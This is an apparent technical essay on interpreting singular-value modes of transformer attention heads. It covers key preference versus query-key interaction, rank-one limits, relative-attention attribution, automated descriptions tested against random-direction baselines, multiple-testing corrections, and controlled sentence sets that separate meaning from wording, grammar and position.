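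The split depends on the text used for the averages. In a collection of surgical reports, nearly every query token might have a high projection on a mode that responds to medical contexts, so the mode would look like a pure key preference. In a mixture of medical and legal text, the same mode would show an interaction. The sample should therefore include contexts where the claimed relation is absent.

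Strong key preferences are common in language models. Many heads put most of their weight on the first token of a text, called an attention sink, when no other token matches the query. Franco and Crovella, in the conference presentation *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, trace sinks to what they call control signals. They show that these signals are on the key token in GPT-2 and on the query token in the language model Gemma-2 2B. Signals in either place can produce a key preference, since a signal that most query tokens carry raises ā. Some singular vectors associated with control signals are nearly identical across several heads, so a mode that recurs throughout a model may reflect sinks more than meaning.

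The importance score that Sanyal and colleagues use to discard modes, σ_k √(var_U var_V), leaves out key preference. var_U and var_V are the variances of the query and key projections within a text, averaged over texts. If query and key tokens vary independently, and the averages ā and b̄ are the same in every text, this score is the standard deviation of the interaction's contribution, multiplied by √d_h. Sanyal and colleagues justify multiplying the two variances by observing that a mode on which all keys have the same projection cannot distinguish between keys. But if every query in the example had a projection of 3, var_U would be zero, and so would the importance score, even though the mode would multiply the odds of the first key by e^3.75, or about 43.

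A measure of the mode's whole effect on attention would replace var_U with the mean square of the query projections, which is var_U + ā². The interaction's share of the effect is var_U / (var_U + ā²). If the query projections have an average of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the share is 10%. Anyone who claims that a mode encodes a relation could report this share alongside the examples.

Sanyal and colleagues' experiments show how much the variances matter. They removed modes from four middle layers of RoBERTa-base and tested it on questions about news articles. The intact model had an F1 of 70.81, where F1 measures overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Choosing which modes to keep by their importance score lowered F1 to 59.77. Choosing by singular value alone lowered it to 20.73, even though this rule kept about ten more modes per head. A mode's singular value is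 therefore a poor indicator of whether the model needs it.

In the last four layers of the same model, which their method had marked as redundant, they kept an average of 29 of 64 modes per head and lost only 0.16 points of F1 on another question-answering dataset. Any key preferences in the discarded modes were therefore unnecessary for that task. In layers where removing modes did more damage, the loss could have come from interactions or from key preferences, and the experiments do not separate them.

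If neither queries nor keys vary along a mode, it has no effect in a model without rotary position embedding. With rotary embedding, as Sanyal and colleagues point out, its contribution depends only on the distance between the tokens. Such a mode is purely positional, whatever words appear in its top examples.

### What a single mode can match

A mode affects an attention score only when the query token has property A and the key token has property B. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) gives an example from a different decomposition of the query and key weights. One component on the query side is strongly active on verbs such as "is" and "are", but on some of these verbs it makes no difference to the model, because it affects attention only when an earlier token activates a matching component on the key side. Someone who described a mode from the tokens with the highest query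 projections could therefore be describing tokens on which the mode has no effect.

On the semantic reading of the carpenter sentence, the mode links a tool to the person whose trade uses it. Testing for A and B together is not enough to make this link. In "The carpenter told the surgeon about the chisel", a mode that tests whether the query is a tool and the key is a tradesperson raises the scores of "carpenter" and "surgeon" alike. To score "carpenter" highest for "chisel", "surgeon" for "scalpel" and "cook" for "ladle", the head has to match the tool's trade to the person's, and one mode cannot do this for three trades.

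The table shows an attempt, with projections in brackets and σ_k / √d_h equal to 1.

| Query token | carpenter (3) | cook (1) | surgeon (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| chisel (2) | 6 | 2 | −4 |
| ladle (1) | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| scalpel (−1) | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The mode gives "carpenter" the highest score for "chisel" and "surgeon" the highest for "scalpel", but it also gives "carpenter" the highest for "ladle". Other projections would not fix this, because every row of scores is a multiple of every other row. A mode ranks the keys in one order when the query projection is positive and in the reverse order when it is negative, so the key in the middle never comes first. The size of the query projection changes only the gaps between the scores.

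To raise the matching trade's score by a fixed amount and score all the others equally, a head needs n − 1 modes for n trades, so a head with 64 modes could do this for at most 65 trades. If the matching trade only has to score highest, two modes are enough for any number of trades, because they can place the trades around a circle and give each tool the direction of its own trade. But the matching trade's lead shrinks as trades are added. With 20 trades, it beats its neighbours by only 5% of its own score, so the head would need very large scores to attend to it clearly. A head that matches many values reliably will therefore probably use many modes to do so.

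*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) takes this into account by estimating how many dimensions a matched property occupies, instead of assuming it occupies only one. A claim that a single mode encodes "same category" or "belongs to the same trade" is implausible from the start unless only two categories are involved. A single mode could, however, link tools in general to tradespeople in general.

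Evidence from GPT-2 Small partly fits this account. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) studied heads involved in indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads that Mary and John went to the store and that John gave a drink to someone, and should continue with "Mary". For each pair of tokens on which a head put more than half its attention, they counted the modes that made up the score. A layer 3 head that detects repeated tokens used a broad set of modes across 256 prompts. They explain this by saying that the head must compare the tokens in all their dimensions. A layer 8 head, which helps the model avoid the repeated name, consistently used about six modes.

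Another head, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one. Franco and Crovella take this to mean that detecting adjacent tokens requires only one dimension. But a single mode cannot pick out the previous token throughout a text. The fifth token's query has to score the fourth token above the fifth, while the sixth token's query has to score the fifth above the fourth. If both queries have the same sign on the mode, it ranks the keys in the same order for both, so it cannot do this. The head probably appeared to use one mode because the count used raw scores, which include the term that the softmax cancels. The dominant mode may raise the scores of many keys by similar amounts, while smaller contributions from other modes determine which key scores highest. The paper also handles bias terms by adding an extra coordinate, always equal to 1, to every token's vector, and this can add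 a constant to a mode's projections.

Franco and Crovella also examined the keys of a head that moves the correct name to the output. The size of a token's projection onto the key directions used by this head cleanly separated names from other words. This is good evidence that the head's keys encode whether a token is a name, but not yet evidence of a relation, because it doesn't show what the query contributes or whether the same names would also score highly with other queries.

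### The second pole

The query with a projection of 2 favours the first key over the second by a factor of 12. A query with a projection of −2 favours the second key over the first by the same factor, since both contributions change sign. Any description of the mode therefore implies predictions about tokens at the negative end, even if it does not mention them.

Suppose a mode links tools to trades on its positive pole. If the query side only encodes whether a token is a tool, most other tokens should have query projections near zero, and the mode should have little effect when they are the query. If pronouns have large negative projections, a pronoun query makes the mode lower the scores of trades and raise the scores of keys with negative projections. If those keys have nothing to do with tools, "links tools to trades" describes at most half of the mode.

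A search for top examples can hide this. Pan and colleagues ranked images by their highest projections, which selects examples from only one pole, determined by the arbitrary sign of the decomposition. Ranking pairs by the product of their projections mixes the two poles. A better search collects examples for each pole separately and also checks pairs whose projections have opposite signs, since the mode should lower their scores.

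Sometimes only one pole occurs in practice. If every query projection lies between 2 and 4, the mode ranks the keys in the same order for all queries, and only the size of the score differences between keys varies, by up to a factor of two. That variation may still reflect something about the query, but it is a much weaker relation than the word "links" suggests.

A single dimension with two poles can encode a choice between two alternatives. *Talking Heads* (2024) reports one-dimensional components in GPT-2 that control which of two names a later head avoids. Replacing a head's output with scaled versions of such a component could steer the later head's attention. The component encoded the relative position of the names, regardless of which names they were. Someone who saw only the head's successes could easily have described the component in terms of who gives and who receives.

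Franco and colleagues may have found a head that uses both poles when they analyzed the same task with ACC++, their tracing method. They compared prompts that name the recipient before the giver in the opening clause with prompts that reverse the order. One GPT-2 head that moves names to the output received signals on the same token in both kinds of prompt, but the signals in one kind had negative cosine similarity with those in the other. This would be expected if the head used opposite poles of the same modes. However, the comparison combines all the signals for each kind of prompt into one vector, so it cannot show whether any single mode changed sign.

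### Which modes carry a head's attention

To divide a head's preference among its modes, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, use relative attention. For a query token i and m key tokens, the relative attention on key j is its score minus the average score of the others:

r_ij = s_ij − (sum of s_il over all l ≠ j) / (m − 1)

Relative attention is linear in the scores, so it splits exactly into one contribution per mode. Mode k contributes σ_k a_i (b_j − b̄') / √d_h, where b̄' is the average key projection of the other tokens. Subtracting this average removes anything the mode adds equally to every key, but it does not remove key preference, so a large contribution to relative attention does not show that the mode relates the two tokens.

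If a key receives more than an equal share of attention, 1/m, its relative attention must be positive. This is because the exponential of its score exceeds the average exponential, which is never smaller than the exponential of the average score. But a key with positive relative attention can still receive less than an equal share. With scores of 1, 5, −10 and −10, the first key has a relative attention of 6 but receives less than 2% of the weight, because the second key receives almost all of it. ACC++ therefore uses the actual softmax weights. On the name task in Gemma-2 2B, its traces contain 87 components on average, compared with 688 for the 2025 method. ACC++ also pairs each earlier component with individual modes, which may explain part of this reduction.

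Franco and colleagues then calculated N_recon, the smallest number of modes whose contributions add up to at least the full relative attention. They did this for 12 heads in Pythia-160M that an earlier study had identified as part of the circuit for the name task. After training, one to four of a head's 64 modes were typically enough, fewer than early in training. A few modes were also enough for most heads in GPT-2, across 128 prompts that varied the names, objects and wording.

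When the count is low, the remaining modes may still be active. If six modes contribute 3, 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2, the relative attention is 5 and N_recon is 2. The other four contributions cancel, though some are as large as one of the two that count. Franco and colleagues also used a measure of concentration that ignores signs, which helps because contributions cannot cancel in it. It divides the square of the average absolute contribution by the average squared contribution. The result is 1 if all modes contribute equally and 1/64 if only one mode contributes. This measure also fell during training, and the fall disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors while keeping the same singular values. The concentration therefore depends on the directions of the singular vectors and does not follow from a few large singular values.

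The evidence is narrower for semantic relations. The Pythia result comes from a single prompt, in which Simon gives a basketball to Andrew, and the 12 heads track repeated names and positions. Franco and Crovella's 2024 paper found similarly small counts on the opening tokens of 256 passages of general text, but those counts were based on raw scores. Nobody has shown that a head that computes a semantic relation would need equally few modes. If the relation involves matching many values, the rank-one limit suggests that the head would need more.

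A mode's contribution to an attention score depends on its two projections as well as its singular value, so modes with small singular values can contribute the most, as they often do in the Pythia heads. For example, a mode with σ = 0.5 and projections of 8 and 6 adds 3 to a score, while a mode with σ = 6 and projections of 0.5 and 0.8 adds 0.3.

A study that inspects only the first few modes of each head could therefore describe those modes correctly and still miss the ones that determine where the head attends. Finding no semantic modes among the first few would reveal little about the head, and finding one would not show that the head uses it on ordinary text. It makes more sense to choose modes by their contributions to relative attention, measured on varied text that includes cases where the head does not attend to the pair in question. In the four GPT-2 heads that Franco and Crovella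 examined in 2024, completely different modes contributed to the raw scores when the head was concentrating on one token and when it was not. Choosing modes by relative attention will bring in more weak ones. In the toy model, the weakest mode was the one that combined several feature pairs, so the top examples of a weak mode need particular care.

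## Descriptions of a mode and what random directions score

The first evidence about a mode's meaning is usually a description. A researcher can list the vocabulary entries closest to the mode's two directions, read the passages where the mode contributes most, or have a language model summarise those passages. These methods produce a description for any pair of directions, even random ones, so a description supports a semantic claim only if it is better than the descriptions produced for random directions.

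### Projection onto the vocabulary

The method that takes the least compute uses only the model's weights. The lookup table holds a starting vector e_t for every token t in the vocabulary, which has about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2. The researcher computes e_t · u_k for each token, sorts the tokens by the result and reads both ends of the list. Doing the same with v_k gives the key side. If "chisel" and "scalpel" come first on the query side, and "carpenter" and "surgeon" on the key side, the mode appears to link tools to trades. Beren Millidge and Sid Black gave an early example in a 2022 post. They listed the tokens closest to singular vectors of GPT-2's weight matrices and found many of the lists coherent.

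These lists cannot show that a mode responds to meaning in context, because a word such as "plane" has the same starting vector whichever sense is meant. In the first layer, where tokens are still close to their starting vectors, the lists describe fairly fully what a mode responds to. In later layers the residual stream has changed, and the lists may not describe the mode's behaviour at all.

A random direction can also produce a coherent list, because words with related meanings tend to have similar starting vectors and so tend to appear together on any list. Suppose that the projections of 50,000 tokens on a random direction follow a normal distribution and that "scalpel" comes first. A token whose starting vector has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with that of "scalpel" then has about a one in five chance of being in the top ten, compared with one in 5,000 for an arbitrary token, and a few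 such neighbours are enough to make the list look surgical.

Nearest neighbours can also mislead when the right concept is missing from the list. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) decompose the matrices that determine what heads copy in CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. They match each singular vector to a pool of phrases, and point out that a vector for a red apple would match only "red" or "apple" if the pool had no phrase for both. They therefore build up each vector from several phrases, one at a time. The rule for choosing the next phrase favours phrases that cover what is still missing and that resemble those already chosen. One vector comes out as a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases. This description may well be right, but the rule tends to select similar phrases for any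 vector, so their coherence is weak evidence. It would be more informative to compare how much of the vector its phrases reconstruct with how much of a random vector the same method reconstructs.

### Automatic descriptions of modes

Top passages use token vectors in context, which avoids the main weakness of vocabulary lists. Franco and colleagues automated this approach for the signals that ACC++ finds, which are pieces of earlier components' output that cause a head to attend to a token. Each signal lies on only one side of the head, so they first find the direction on the other side that interacts with it most strongly. For a query-side signal p, this direction is M^T p, rescaled to length one. If p is a single query direction u_k, then M^T u_k = σ_k v_k, so the other direction is v_k and the pair is mode k. Most ACC++ signals use one singular direction, so most of these descriptions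 should describe singular modes.

The pipeline runs the model on 10,000 texts from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, in pieces of 32 tokens. It scores each pair of tokens by the product of their projections on the two directions and keeps the 40 highest-scoring passages. A language model receives these passages, with the query and key tokens marked, and writes one short description. A second model, the judge, receives the description, the 20 highest-scoring passages and 20 random ones, and labels each passage by whether its marked tokens fit the description.

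Franco and colleagues ran this pipeline on signals from 100 prompts of the name task: 13,406 in GPT-2 Small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B. They then applied Fisher's exact test to each signal. Suppose the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top passages and 9 of the 20 random ones. The test's p-value is the probability that at least 17 of these 26 acceptances would fall on top passages if they were distributed at random among all 40, which is 0.009. They counted a signal as interpretable if it passed a cutoff that keeps the expected share of false positives among passing signals at or below 5% in each layer. By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

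An imprecise description can pass this test. The one with 17 and 9 acceptances passes, although it fits almost half of the random passages. That example is close to the typical result for GPT-2 Small, where the median accuracy is 0.70 and the judge accepts a median of 85% of top passages. In Gemma-2 2B, the medians are 0.60 and 80%, which correspond to about 16 top passages and 12 random ones. The probability for those counts is 0.15, so the description fails. For comparison, Franco and colleagues cite a median accuracy of 0.76 for SAE features from earlier work.

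The results also show that a fluent description is weak evidence by itself. The first model had instructions to report that it had found no valid interpretation unless it was more than 90% certain of one. It reported this for fewer than 1% of signals in each model studied, yet between 37% and 69% of signals failed the test.

Two details of the pipeline affect how far the percentages apply to modes in general. The 20 top passages shown to the judge are among the 40 the first model used to write the description, so the score partly measures how well the description fits the examples it was written from. Ranking by the product of two projections also mixes the mode's two poles, so a single description has to cover both. If the poles are unrelated, this could make the mode look less interpretable than it is.

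The sample is also probably smaller than it seems. The ranking of passages depends only on the mode, so two signals that use the same single mode in the same head have the same top passages, even if they come from different earlier components. GPT-2 Small has 9,216 modes, and a single task uses only some of them. The published margin of error for GPT-2 Small, 62% to 64%, is what 13,406 independent signals would give, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. Because all the signals come from one task, the percentages do not estimate the share of interpretable modes in the whole model.

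The test's most important limitation is that it compares top passages with random passages, not singular directions with random directions. The top passages for a random direction are also unusual in some way, and a capable language model may identify how. A random direction could then pass the test, so a pass does not show that the mode is special. Franco and colleagues present their criterion as a way to tell signal from noise and call the descriptions suggestive but not conclusive, which seems right.

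### How a word list can look like a meaning

Suppose a mode responds to ten words that all name tools, and the description is "names of tools". The judge accepts every top passage because each contains one of the ten words. It rejects the random passages because tool names are rare. If one token in 5,000 names a tool, the 40 tokens marked in 20 random passages will almost never include one. The description "one of these ten words" would get the same score.

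The judge could tell the two descriptions apart only from passages that contain an eleventh tool or use one of the ten words in another sense. The eleventh tool will not appear among the top passages, because the mode does not respond to it, and it is too rare to turn up among the random ones. One of the ten words may appear among the top passages in another sense, but a judge with a loose description can easily overlook this. The sampling therefore almost guarantees that the test misses the difference that matters most for a semantic claim.

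Franco and colleagues use one signal to explain how a GPT-2 head finds the right name in a sentence where Jack and Kelly go to the garden and Jack then gives someone a basketball. A language model described the signal as the second element in a parallel pair or sequence, which fits "Kelly". But the passages printed for this signal come almost entirely from code and mathematical notation, with variables such as "col1" and "col2" or "ballX" and "ballY". In each passage, the query token comes directly before a "2" or a "y". The signal may track second elements in general, or places where the model is about to predict one of these two characters. Passages with "first" and "second", or with pairs of names in ordinary prose, would help to decide which.

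Other ACC++ descriptions are explicitly lexical, such as that of a signal in Gemma-2 2B that responds to the name "Dallas". An accurate description of such a signal would count towards the interpretable share as much as a description of a semantic relation would.

### Descriptions of untrained models

If descriptions can succeed by picking out words, then an untrained network should also yield good descriptions, provided that it represents different words differently. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of each model and had a language model describe 100 features from each autoencoder.

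They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained matrix. The third was the same but kept the trained embedding table. They also ran a control that used the trained weights but gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared, so the network could not recognise words.

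The judge had to tell passages with the right tokens marked from passages with the wrong tokens marked. The score was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance. In the largest model, the curves for trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Random networks did relatively worse in the smallest models. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores do not show that a method has found anything the model learned.

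Two of the features show why. One, in an untrained network, responds to the word "trainers". Its top passages include trainers who help people choose equipment at a tennis club, "task trainers" used in simulations, and Asics running shoes, but its description begins with nouns for people who train others, which fits only the tennis club passage. The other, in a random network with the trained lookup table, responds to the word "small" in all its printed passages, but its description is a category, adjectives of size. A reader who saw only these descriptions would think the networks grouped words by meaning.

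Heap and colleagues suggest a simple check for features that respond to a single word. For the top passages of a feature, let p_t be the share of the total activation that falls on token t. The entropy is then

H = −Σ p_t log₂ p_t

The entropy is 0 if all the activation falls on one token and 3.3 bits if it is spread evenly over ten. In the trained models, entropy rose from early to late layers, while in the random networks it stayed low. Random features with higher entropy tended to have worse descriptions. Only the trained model had features that combined high entropy with good descriptions, and Heap and colleagues regard these as the more complex, semantic features.

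This check is easy to apply to each pole of a mode, separately for queries and keys. Low entropy would be strong evidence for a lexical reading. High entropy would rule out that the mode responds to a single word, but not that it responds to a list of ten. It also would not show that the mode distinguishes between two senses of a word.

The findings may not carry over fully to singular modes. Heap and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each random network, so the autoencoder could search for directions that isolate frequent words. The singular vectors of a random matrix do not come from such a search, so their descriptions could be worse. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which trained networks clearly did better than random ones, including one of description scores in one-layer transformers and one of models that play chess.

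### Descriptions of random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised the directions instead. Each feature in a sparse autoencoder has an encoder direction, which determines which tokens activate the feature, and a decoder direction, which the feature adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the token's vector. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary autoencoders and three restricted kinds: one with frozen random encoder directions, one with frozen random decoder directions, and one whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

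For a layer of Gemma-2 2B, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features of each kind and predicted which of 100 passages would activate each feature. Its average accuracy was 0.90 for features from ordinary training and 0.88 (0.87 in the paper's abstract) for features whose decoder directions were held near their random starting values.

The small gap has limited relevance to singular modes. That restricted autoencoder still learned its encoder directions, which determine which passages activate a feature. A mode's u_k and v_k also read from tokens, so random encoder directions are the closer comparison. With those, only about 30% of features reached an accuracy above 0.7. Learned directions for reading tokens therefore generally get better descriptions than random ones. But 30% is still a large share for random directions, and enough to supply many convincing examples.

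Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession or a language, can identify that concept. Ordinary autoencoders reached an accuracy of 0.72, and those with random encoder directions reached 0.64; guessing would give 0.50. They note that with 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The scores were also 0.72 and 0.64 on a test of editing facts.

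Korznikov and colleagues describe the restricted autoencoders as matching the ordinary ones, but their statistical tests support a weaker claim. Ordinary autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and in 20 of 30 on editing facts. Each comparison used only three training runs, so the tests may have missed small but real differences in the rest. The results do show that a good score needs to be compared with a random baseline. The researchers call their work a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

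A separate experiment used artificial data, where the true features were known, to check autoencoders' directions against them. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, some far more common than others. The autoencoders accounted for about 71% of the variance, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones. This is a reason to be cautious about judging singular modes against SAE features, whether by comparing description scores or by treating SAE features as the model's true features.

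Korznikov and colleagues ran a test that bears directly on the galleries Pan and colleagues used for vision transformers. They compared sparse autoencoders for four layers of CLIP's image model with copies with random weights. For each feature, they showed images from the top of its activation range and from lower down. Some trained features in two of the layers responded to clearer concepts than the random ones did, but many trained features in the other two layers remained ambiguous.

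### Baselines for a singular mode

A singular mode allows several baselines, which keep different properties of the mode and so rule out different explanations for a good description.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a better score for the real mode rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random directions | The model, the text and the describer | Any direction would have got a good description |
| Random directions matched to the data covariance | Also the directions in which tokens vary most | The mode only benefits from high variance |
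| Rotations within the head's own subspace | Also everything the head can read | The whole head is easy to describe |
| Query directions with the wrong key directions | Both directions of real modes | The two sides are easy to describe but unrelated |
| An untrained model | The architecture and the text | The description needs nothing that training adds |

Uniform random directions are the weakest baseline. In GPT-2 Small, a head's query and key each read from only 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. On average, a twelfth of a random direction's squared length lies in those dimensions. A mode may therefore get a better description than a random direction only because it lies in the part of the stream that the head reads.

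Directions matched to the covariance come from a normal distribution with the same covariance as real token vectors, rescaled to length one, so they favour the directions along which tokens vary most. They may not be a stricter baseline than uniform directions. When Korznikov and colleagues tried both kinds as random encoder directions, the matched ones were worse at identifying concepts in three of four comparisons on Gemma-2 2B, possibly because they concentrate in the same few dimensions and duplicate each other. The paper compares the two kinds on identifying concepts and editing facts but not on description scores, so it would be sensible to report both baselines for modes.

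A more demanding baseline is to mix the head's own directions by applying a random 64-by-64 rotation to its 64 query directions and another to its 64 key directions. The mixtures span the same subspaces as the original directions, so the head as a whole has access to the same information. If the mixtures get equally good descriptions, the head may well deal with a topic such as medicine, but there is no reason to think that one of its singular modes encodes a particular relation.

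The baseline most relevant to a relation combines u_k with the key direction v_l of another mode. Suppose mode 3 links tools to trades and mode 8 links dates to events. Passages that score highest on u_3 and v_8 will contain a tool and an event, and a language model can describe them as "tools mentioned together with events". M contains no such link, because the product of these two projections does not contribute to its score. If descriptions of mismatched pairs score as well as descriptions of real modes, the description scores reflect the query and key sides separately. The ACC++ pipeline does not include this comparison, though it would need no new model or text. In models with rotary embedding, the comparison should use pairs whose interaction C_kl(Δ) stays near zero, because mismatched directions can interact at non-zero distances.

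The most useful untrained model for this question keeps the trained embedding table and randomises everything else. Words with similar uses still start with similar vectors, but the model has no learned way to adjust them to context. If its modes get descriptions as good as the trained model's, the descriptions probably reflect individual words and their similarities.

### A rotation control in practice

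Franco and colleagues used rotated singular vectors as a baseline, not for descriptions but for their sign-free measure of how concentrated a head's relative attention is in a few modes. If the modes contribute v_1 to v_n, the measure is

S(v) = (mean of |v_k|)² / (mean of v_k²)

With contributions of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the mean absolute contribution is 1 and the mean square is 4, so S(v) is 0.25, the lowest value possible for four modes. With contributions of 2, 1, 1 and 0, S(v) is 0.67. Lower values mean that the contributions are concentrated in fewer modes.

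S(v) needs a baseline because it falls well below 1 even for meaningless directions. A contribution is the product of two projections, and products of random numbers vary widely in size. If a head has many modes of equal strength, and the projections are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, S(v) is about (2/π)², or 0.41. If the strengths fall evenly from 6 to 0.5, it is about 0.33. A value of 0.4 in a trained head would therefore not be evidence that the modes match features.

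In Pythia-160M, the rotation removed the fall in S(v) during training, so a few large singular values cannot explain that fall. But Franco and colleagues say only that the rotation preserves the matrix's singular values and rank, which would be true whether they rotated the whole residual stream or only within the head's subspace. If they rotated the whole stream, the result could reflect which subspace the head reads, rather than the particular axes within it.

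The rotation also changes the matrix. Combining the old singular values with new directions changes the head's scores, so the head may no longer attend to the token in question. In the toy model, contributions were much less concentrated when the tokens did not contain the features the head responds to. The rotated heads in Pythia may show the same effect.

It is possible to change the directions without changing the scores. Let b_1 to b_64 be any set of perpendicular directions of length one that span the dimensions the head reads from keys. Then

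M = (M b_1) b_1^T + (M b_2) b_2^T + … + (M b_64) b_64^T

Each term is again the product of one column and one row, and the terms still add up to exactly M. The singular value decomposition is the special case where the query directions M b_k are also perpendicular. A researcher could draw many random sets of b's, compute S(v) for each, and see whether the singular vectors give a lower value. Running the description pipeline on the terms from these random sets would show whether the singular modes are also easier to describe than the terms from other exact ways of splitting up the head.

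### Picking one mode out of thousands

Even with a good baseline, testing thousands of modes can produce many false positives. If none of the 9,216 modes in GPT-2 Small had a valid description, a test with a 5% false positive rate would pass about 461 of them.

If the judge guesses on each of 40 passages, its expected accuracy for any one mode is 0.50, but the highest accuracy among 9,216 modes would be around 0.80. That is higher than the median of 0.76 for SAE features. A paper that shows its best example without saying how many modes its authors searched therefore provides very little evidence.

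The Bonferroni correction, the strictest in common use, divides the error rate by the number of tests. For 9,216 modes, this gives a cutoff of 0.0000054. A description that fits all 20 top passages would then pass only if it fitted at most six of the 20 random ones. This correction makes even one false positive unlikely, which suits a claim about a single remarkable mode, but it also discards many modes with real but weaker effects.

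Controlling the false discovery rate suits a claim about what share of modes is interpretable. The standard procedure, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r at which the p-value is no higher than 0.05 × r/m, and passes every test up to that rank. On average, at most 5% of the passing modes should then be false positives, provided that the tests are independent or positively related in certain ways. The cutoff loosens as more tests pass. If 63% of signals pass, as in GPT-2 Small, it is roughly 0.03, not far from the uncorrected cutoff of 0.05.

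Both corrections assume that a meaningless mode passes an uncorrected test only 5% of the time, and neither helps if that assumption is wrong. The rate may be much higher when the test compares top passages with random passages, because a random direction can have top passages that are easy to describe. If 30% of meaningless modes passed, about 2,765 would pass in GPT-2 Small instead of 461. The 30% is only an illustration, but it matches the share of random encoder directions that scored above 0.7 in Korznikov and colleagues' experiment.

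A better test compares each mode's score with the scores of many random directions that went through the same pipeline. If 9 of 999 rotated directions score at least as high as the mode, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. For a claim about the whole model, comparing pass rates may be enough. If 45% of rotated directions in GPT-2 Small passed the ACC++ test, the published pass rate of 63% would be 18 percentage points higher.

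The simplest way to protect a claim about one mode is to test it on new text. The researcher uses one collection of text to choose the mode and write the description, then fixes the description, the pole and the scoring rule before drawing new top passages and controls from a second collection. Because only one mode is tested on the second collection, an ordinary 5% cutoff is appropriate, however many modes the search covered. If ten modes were chosen and tested, the Bonferroni cutoff would be 0.005. The score will usually drop on the new text, because the search favoured modes that scored well partly by chance on the old text.

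The second collection should also contain a different kind of text from the first. New passages from the same source share its patterns, so a mode that responds to "2" in code will do well on more code. The passages should cover the mode's whole range, not just the top. Asking a judge whether a feature is active makes sense for sparse autoencoders, because most of their features are inactive on most tokens. A mode has some projection on every token, so it is more informative to have a language model predict the size and sign of the mode's contribution for passages across the range, then correlate the predictions with the real values. Heap and colleagues mention an older method of this kind, simulation scoring, which they avoided because of the compute it requires. That amount of compute should be manageable for a single mode already singled out as semantic.

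## Word sets that separate meaning from wording, grammar and position

Testing a description on new passages of ordinary text can show that it was not a fluke, but meaning, wording, grammar and position still vary together in those passages. To tell which of the four the mode encodes, a researcher has to write sentences in which they change separately.

### One relation in seven sentences

Suppose a mode seems to link instruments to the professions that use them, and "violinist" and "bow" form one of its top pairs. Tokens attend only backwards, so if "bow" is the query, it must come after "violinist", and the text before it must settle whether the bow belongs to a violin or a ship. "Violinist" is also the key token under test, so it should not be the only clue. The sentences below therefore include another, such as rosin, the resin that players rub on a bow. The last four columns show the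 contribution expected from the mode, under each reading of it, between the italicized query and the person mentioned before it.

| Sentence | What changes | Semantic | Lexical | Syntactic | Positional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The violinist rubbed rosin on the *bow*. | – | high | high | high | high |
| The violinist watched waves from the *bow*. | Meaning | low | high | high | high |
| The fiddler rubbed rosin on the *bow*. | Wording | high | low | high | high |
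| The violinist rubbed butter on the *toast*. | Words and relation | low | low | high | high |
| They sold the violinist some rosin for the *bow*. | Grammar | high | high | low | high |
| The violinist rubbed the last of her rosin on the *bow*. | Distance | high | high | high | low |

The sentence about waves has the same grammar as the original, and "violinist" is again five words before "bow". Both sentences begin with "The violinist", and later words cannot affect a key token's vector, so "violinist" has the same vector in both. Any difference in the mode's contribution must therefore come from "bow". If there is no difference, the mode does not distinguish the two senses, and the semantic reading is wrong for this pair.

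The sentence about the fiddler can provide stronger evidence against the semantic reading than for it. A mode that does not respond to "fiddler" probably depends on the word "violinist". But a mode that responds to both words may contain a short list of musicians, or may only reflect the similarity of the two words' starting vectors.

The seventh sentence reverses the order: "Rubbed with rosin, the bow still annoyed the young *violinist*." Now "violinist" is the query and "bow" is the key. The contribution depends on the projections of "violinist" on u_k and "bow" on v_k, neither of which affected the contribution in the other sentences. A mode through which instruments attend to earlier professions need not respond to this order, so a low contribution would not count against it. The researcher should decide before the test whether the claim covers one direction or both.

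A mode could also pass all of these tests by linking any two words about music. "The violinist played badly at the *concert*" keeps the topic and the distance between the two words but removes the relation between a profession and its instrument. A high contribution here would suggest that the mode tracks shared topics.

### Choosing words for comparison

A high contribution for "violinist" and "bow" may come mostly from one of the two words. To find out, the researcher can replace each word separately. Suppose that σ_k / √d_h is 1, that "bow" and "toast" have query projections of 2 and 0.6, and that "violinist" and "bystander" have key projections of 1.5 and 1.25. The contributions are then:

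| Query token | violinist | bystander |
|---|---|---|
| bow | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| toast | 0.90 | 0.75 |

"Violinist" and "bow" have the highest contribution, 3.00, but "bystander" and "bow" also have a contribution of 2.50. The part that depends on the combination is 3.00 − 2.50 − 0.90 + 0.75 = 0.35. This is the interaction from the earlier split between interaction and key preference, calculated here from chosen words instead of averages over a corpus.

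The right comparison word depends on the claim. A single mode cannot match many professions to their own instruments, so the claim is more plausibly about professions and instruments in general. In that case, "surgeon" should score about as high as "violinist" when the query is "bow", and only a word for someone without a relevant profession, such as "bystander", is a fair control.

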